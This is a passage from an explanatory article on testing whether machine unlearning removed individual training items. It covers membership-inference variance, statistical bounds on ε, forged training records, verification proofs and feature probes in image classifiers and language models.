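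For a frontier model, the tester has no retrained model to compare with, but can use new facts of the same form, which the model has certainly never seen. If the model relearns a removed fact in 5 training steps but takes 50 to learn comparable new facts, it probably retained some information about the removed fact. This assumes that the old and new facts are equally easy to learn, which is more plausible for invented biographies than for real people.

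### Which test fits which item?

The tests differ in what the tester needs, how much computation they take and how they can go wrong.

| Test | Access needed | Cost | Failures it can miss | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models | The fine-tuning data and method, and the pre-trained model | Dozens of fine-tuning runs, plus unlearning | Anything learned in pre-training | Comparison models that lack other related items |
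| Extraction | Token probabilities, or many samples | One query per passage for its probability | The same facts in other words; most over-forgetting | Text that a retrained model would also predict |
| Planted canaries | Control of the data before training | No extra training runs for a simple comparison; dozens for a formal unlearning audit | Real items that are harder to remove than the canaries | Canaries that are more unusual than any real item |
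| Rephrased questions | Ordinary queries | Hundreds of queries or more | Wordings that nobody tried; over-forgetting | Correct guesses |
| Brief retraining | The weights, or a fine-tuning service | One or more short training runs | Traces that return only after longer training | Facts the model could infer or learn from the retraining data |

Shadow models and planted canaries come too late or cover the wrong data when someone asks a developer to remove a blog post from a model's pre-training data. The developer can instead measure how likely the model is to reproduce the post, ask the model about its contents in many ways, and run a short retraining test on related text. If any of these tests recovers a detail that nobody could guess and no other document contains, the removal has failed. Even if they recover nothing, the developer cannot tell whether the post is at its target value or far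 beyond it.

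## How certain can a verdict on a single item be?

A per-example test can give different answers about the same item when run on models that differ only by chance. Hayes and colleagues measured this with U-LiRA on CIFAR-10. For each of 5,000 images, they used 100 models that had unlearned the image with SCRUB and 100 that had never trained on it. The only source of randomness was the order of the data.

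The attack made errors even on an image that looked easy to judge because the two kinds of shadow model gave it very different confidence values. Across the 100 models that had unlearned this image, its average membership probability was above 90%. But in ten of them, the attack wrongly concluded that the image had never been in the training data, and in ten more, the probability was below 60%. The attack also made errors on the models that had never trained on the image. For many of the other images, the probability varied widely from model to model.

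### The procedure and the released model

SCRUB could leave an image detectable in about 90% of runs even if U-LiRA does not detect it in the released model. The first finding describes the procedure and the second describes only one result of it, so a developer who has only the second cannot infer that SCRUB works. The formal definition of unlearning concerns the procedure, but a person who asks for a deletion is affected by the released model.

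Even a retrained model can fail a test on one item. For the photograph in the first section, retrained models had a mean loss of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so about 95% of them had a loss between 1.2 and 2.8. A tester who treats any loss outside this range as a failed removal will reject about one retrained model in 20, although none of them trained on the photograph.

A developer could also exploit chance. If the attack misses an image in 10% of runs, it has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of missing it in at least one of ten runs. The developer could release the model from that run without mentioning the others, which would make an unreliable procedure look successful. This is much harder with a large forget set, because the attack would have to miss every item in the same run.

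### How many models and items are enough?

Suppose a test raises no false alarms in 100 models that never trained on an item. Its false alarm rate could still be about 3%, because a test with that rate has a 5% chance of raising none (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, if a test raises no false alarms in n models, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 models.

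If a developer tests 1,000 items, each at a false positive rate of 1%, the test will flag about 10 (usually between 4 and 16) by chance, even if every item was removed perfectly. If it flags 30, about 20 of those are probably real failures, but the developer can't tell which ones from the result.

One remedy is a stricter rule with a false-alarm rate of 0.005% per item, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among 1,000 items below about 5%. Confirming that rate directly would take about 60,000 models per item. In practice, testers fit a curve to results from a few dozen or a few hundred models and estimate the rate from its tail. This estimate can be badly wrong if the curve has the wrong shape, as Hayes and colleagues found with Gaussian curves.

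Testing the 30 flagged items again on newly trained and unlearned models takes far less computation. About ten of the original flags were chance results, and a second test at 1% would probably clear all ten. However, the second test only shows whether the procedure fails on those items. Repeating the test on the released model gives the same outputs, including any that were unusual by chance.

Small control groups add further uncertainty. With 250 never-seen items, as in some of the experiments by Naderloui and colleagues, a 1% false positive rate means only two or three false alarms. Two false alarms in 250 are compatible with a true false positive rate from about 0.1% to 2.9%. A detection rate of 10% is ten times what guessing would give if the true false positive rate is 1%, but only about three and a half times if it is 2.9%.

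### From error rates to a bound on ε

As the organisers of the 2023 competition did, a tester can estimate ε from a rule's error rates. If the rule flags a photograph in a share TPR of unlearned models and a share FPR of retrained ones, then

ε ≥ log[(TPR − δ) / FPR].

Suppose the rule flags 90 of 100 unlearned models and 10 of 100 retrained ones, and δ is zero. The observed rates give an estimate for ε of log(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.2, but both rates depend partly on luck. To get a lower bound, the tester replaces each rate with the least favourable value consistent with the data. With 95% confidence that both limits hold, the true detection rate is at least 82.4% and the true false alarm rate is at most 17.6%, so ε is at least log(0.824/0.176) ≈ 1.5.

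The number of models also limits how large a bound the test can establish. Even if the rule flagged all 100 unlearned models and none of the retrained ones, the bound would be only about 3.3. Showing that ε is at least 6 would take about 1,500 models of each kind.

A tester who tries many rules and reports the best one tends to overestimate ε, because that rule partly fits the noise in the particular models tested. The tester can avoid this by choosing the rule on half of the models and measuring its error rates on the other half.

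### Stable averages and unstable decisions

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind of instability in language models, though the test did not involve unlearning. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and attacked them with LiRA. In realistic conditions, with one pass through a training set of the recommended size for each model, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. For the largest model it was 0.553, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Repeated training made the attack stronger. In a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

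The researchers then trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the seed that controls the order of the data. They attacked every copy with the same 128 shadow models. The average AUC was 0.752, with a standard deviation of 0.007, so a tester who looked only at this score would consider the attack very stable.

For each text, they measured how often two copies lead to different decisions. If the attack flags a text in a share p of the copies, two randomly chosen copies disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.5 when p is one half. They called a text's decisions coin flips if a statistical test could not distinguish p from one half, which with 127 copies means the attack flagged the text in about 41% to 59% of them.

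At a false positive rate of 2%, decisions for 18.4% of the training texts were coin flips. Under a looser criterion that counts any p between about 28% and 72% as a coin flip, the share was 39.8%. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct detections were still coin flips.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that when the decision on a text is effectively a coin flip, a correct decision is not reliable evidence of membership. Their figures suggest that this applies more to a clean result, where the attack does not flag the text, than to a flag. Only 0.03% of the texts outside the training set had coin-flip decisions. Because the split between the two groups was random, most of the unstable training texts would probably have been flagged much less often if the models had not trained on them. If the attack flags a text in 50% of the models that trained on it and 2% of those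 that did not, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 25, while a clean result only roughly halves them. A developer who wants to show that removal worked has to rely on the clean result, which is the weaker evidence.

The order of the data probably explains part of the instability. Texts that came late in training were generally easier to detect, and models partly forgot those that came early. Changing the seed moves a text to a different point in training. Longer texts and those with unusual words also tended to be easier to detect.

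Comparisons of attacks often leave out variation between seeds. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for membership tests on language models, notes that none of the methods it compares had been reported with several seeds, because of the cost. It also uses fixed seeds, and estimates uncertainty by resampling the test texts. Resampling shows how much a score depends on which texts are in the test, but not how much the verdict on one text would change with another seed.

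### Do different tests flag the same items?

Two attacks can have the same average success and still disagree about individual items. In the 2025 study, LiRA was better at low false positive rates when the attacker had both shadow models that had trained on the text and ones that had not, while another attack, RMIA, was better when the attacker had only the latter. These comparisons are averages, so they do not show whether the two attacks flagged the same texts.

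The study compared membership inference with extraction on individual texts. The researchers took the 1,000 texts that LiRA most reliably identified as training data in a 140-million-parameter model, and calculated how likely the model was to complete each one from its first 50 tokens. They found no correlation between the two kinds of risk. A text can pass an extraction test and still be easy to identify as training data, so anyone reporting a verdict has to say which test it is based on.

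Studies also disagree about how many copies of a text must be in the training data before a simple test can detect it. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports that the loss gives no signal above noise for texts with 1 to 1,000 copies, and is informative only above that range. In *Hubble*, a loss-based attack perfectly separated randomly inserted texts with 64 copies from texts that were not inserted. A detection threshold from one model and dataset may therefore not hold for another, and when a loss-based test finds no trace of a text that had few copies, the test may just have been too weak.

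### Why the weights cannot prove removal

All these tests look for evidence that removal failed. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that no inspection of the weights can prove that it succeeded. At each step, training on a batch of b examples changes the weights w according to

w_new = w − (η/b) · Σ (gradient of the loss on each example),

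where η is the learning rate. Only the average gradient matters, so two different batches with almost the same average produce almost the same weights.

A dishonest developer can use this to forge a record of training. The record lists the weights at each training step and the batch used to compute the next weights. A verifier checks it by repeating the steps, and accepts small differences because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. The forgery takes four steps.

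1. **Find the steps** whose batches contained the photograph.
2. **Draw replacement batches** at random from the rest of the data.
3. **Calculate the update** that each replacement would produce from the same starting weights.
4. **Record the closest match** in place of the original batch.

The photograph no longer appears in the record, but the weights are unchanged. If a model counts as unlearned whenever its weights could have come from training without the photograph, the developer can meet the standard by doing nothing. The record doesn't prove removal either, because the verifier can't distinguish this record from an honest one.

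Large batches make forgery easier because one photograph in a batch of 1,000 contributes a thousandth of the average, and random batches tend to have similar averages. Thudi and colleagues prove that if a developer can choose the batch size and collect unlimited new data, almost any dataset is part of a larger one that a completely different dataset can imitate to within any tolerance above zero.

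They also tried the attack on a small classifier of handwritten digits. In 100 trials with batches of 1,000, the best replacement led to weights about 0.000001 away from the recorded ones. When they drew replacements from only 1,000 images, the distance was still below 0.0001. These trials replaced individual steps and did not forge a complete record. The distances are also absolute, and a normal update at their learning rate may itself be small, so the matches may be less close than they appear.

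Behavioural tests are still useful despite this argument, because they can contradict a forged record. Forging a record leaves the model unchanged, so its loss on the photograph is still 0.05, while models actually retrained without the photograph have a mean loss of 2.0. Ordinary training chooses its batches at random and would almost never produce such a low loss without the photograph. The test cannot contradict the record for a typical image whose loss is about the same with or without training on it, but in that case there was little to remove.

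Other researchers question how practical forgery is. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that a randomly drawn data point has a vanishingly small chance of working as a forgery unless someone has engineered the data. It also cites earlier work that found exact forgery unrealistic when computers store numbers with fixed precision. These results are less reassuring if the verifier accepts approximate matches, because a developer can then search many batches for one that is close enough. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes that forgery also matters for membership inference. A developer accused of keeping someone's data could respond to a positive test with a record that omits the data.

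### Verifying the process

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make verifiable claims only about the algorithm, and that outsiders need a way to check that the developer ran it. One option is a zero-knowledge proof, which can show cryptographically that a particular computation took place without revealing the training data or the weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning and adds defences against two known ways of forging batches, one that samples them at random and one that replaces removed examples with similar ones from the same class.

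Such proofs are harder to design for unlearning than for training. A proof of training protects a developer against someone who has stolen the model and has no record of how it was made. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) points out that with unlearning, the person who might cheat is the model's owner, who has the original data and model. The survey lists the time and resources needed for verification among the open problems.

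A valid proof also leaves gaps. Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer could find the replacement batches in advance and actually train on them. The proof would then be correct, but the batches would still imitate the deleted photograph. Preventing this requires control over where the data comes from and how the developer chooses it. A rule against changing old records would not be enough, because the developer could create a new one. A proof that a record was left out also does not rule out a copy under another name.

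Whether the proof shows removal depends on the method. If the developer retrained from scratch, or retrained the affected part of a sharded model, the proof is strong evidence of removal, provided that the developer didn't manipulate the batches. If the developer ran SCRUB, the proof shows only that SCRUB ran, and the image that U-LiRA detected in 90 of 100 models would be just as detectable. Approximate methods therefore require both proof that the method ran and tests of how well it works on individual items.

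### Traces inside the model

An unlearned model can also pass tests of its outputs and still differ internally from a retrained one. Two 2026 studies examined this in image classifiers. Both removed whole classes, such as all dog pictures, so their results do not directly apply to single photographs.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, used a linear probe, which meant keeping the network's internal features fixed and training a new, simple output layer to recognise the classes, including the removed one. If the probe recognises the removed class, the features still contain enough information to separate it from the others. The table shows accuracy on the removed class in experiments that removed only one.

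| Model | CIFAR-10: normal output | CIFAR-10: probe | CIFAR-100: probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained | 0% | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Random relabelling | 0% | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 67.2% |

Gao and colleagues interpret the high probe accuracy as a sign that many methods mainly disconnect the features from the output layer. The probe alone cannot prove this, because features learned from other classes also help it recognise the removed class. On CIFAR-10, it recognised that class 77.4% of the time in a retrained model that had never trained on it. The two relabelling methods are well above that figure, which suggests that some of the original training remains, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ are below it. On CIFAR-100, all four methods are below the retrained model, so the probe gives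 no evidence of leftover training there.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) used ten models retrained with different seeds as the reference and measured how similarly two networks represent the same images, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the removed CIFAR-10 class, another retrained model had an average similarity of 0.80 to the ten, compared with 0.58 for the original model and 0.52 for the model unlearned with SCRUB. SCRUB had therefore moved the features slightly further from those of retrained models, even though accuracy on the removed class had fallen to zero. Models that had passed the output tests also relearned the removed class faster.

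The outputs of some of these models had not really matched the retrained model's either. A membership attack scored 26.3% on the retrained model but only 4.2% and 4.9% after two of the methods. Yong and colleagues count lower scores as better, but both are far from the retrained model's score.

A difference in features does not always mean that the removed data left a trace. Yong and colleagues prove that two networks can give identical outputs and still represent images differently, and unlearning may change the features in ways unrelated to the deleted class. The comparison also uses only ten reference models. If the normal range ran from the lowest to the highest of their values, another retrained model would fall outside it 18% of the time. The researchers resampled the models 10,000 times to build their intervals, but resampling does not add new models.

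Yong and colleagues' rule for reporting results would also suit single items. Its three outcomes are "Detected", "No signature" and "Inconclusive". "No signature" means only that the test found no difference from retraining, and they say it does not certify complete forgetting.

### What a report on each item could state

A developer with the resources to train reference models could publish results in the following form. In this invented example, the developer ran a per-example attack on 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models, and decided in advance to accept a difference of less than 10 percentage points.

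| Photograph | Flagged after unlearning | Flagged after retraining | Difference, with 95% interval | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80 points (70 to 86) | Detected |
| B | 14 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 6 points (−3 to 15) | Inconclusive |
| C | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0 points (−5 to 5) | No trace found |
| D | – | – | – | Not tested |

The report should name the attack, its false positive rate and the number of never-seen items used to estimate that rate. It should also say whether each flagged item's loss was below or above its target, since under-forgetting and over-forgetting need different remedies. A separate column should give the result for the released model, along with the number of unlearning runs the developer tried before choosing that model.

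Readers need to know how many reference models there were, what data they were trained on, and whether they were the same size as the released model. There will usually be no reference models for an item in a large language model's pre-training data, so the developer can report only which prompts failed to recover the item and after how many attempts.

The acceptable difference between unlearned and retrained models depends on what is at stake. If the attack flagged a photograph in 5% of unlearned models and 0.1% of retrained ones, ε would be at least 3.9, but a test with 100 models of each kind could easily miss the difference. If the developer tests 1,000 photographs, some of the confidence intervals will be wrong by chance, so the developer should either widen them or state how many errors to expect.

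The report should list the items with the largest differences, but the largest of 1,000 differences is probably exaggerated by luck. Testing the worst items again on new models gives a fairer estimate.

If the developer tests a random 200 of 1,000 photographs and detects none, it can be 95% confident that at most 13 of the 1,000 are still detectable. Someone whose photograph was not among the 200 can learn how often the procedure fails, but has no verdict on their own photograph.
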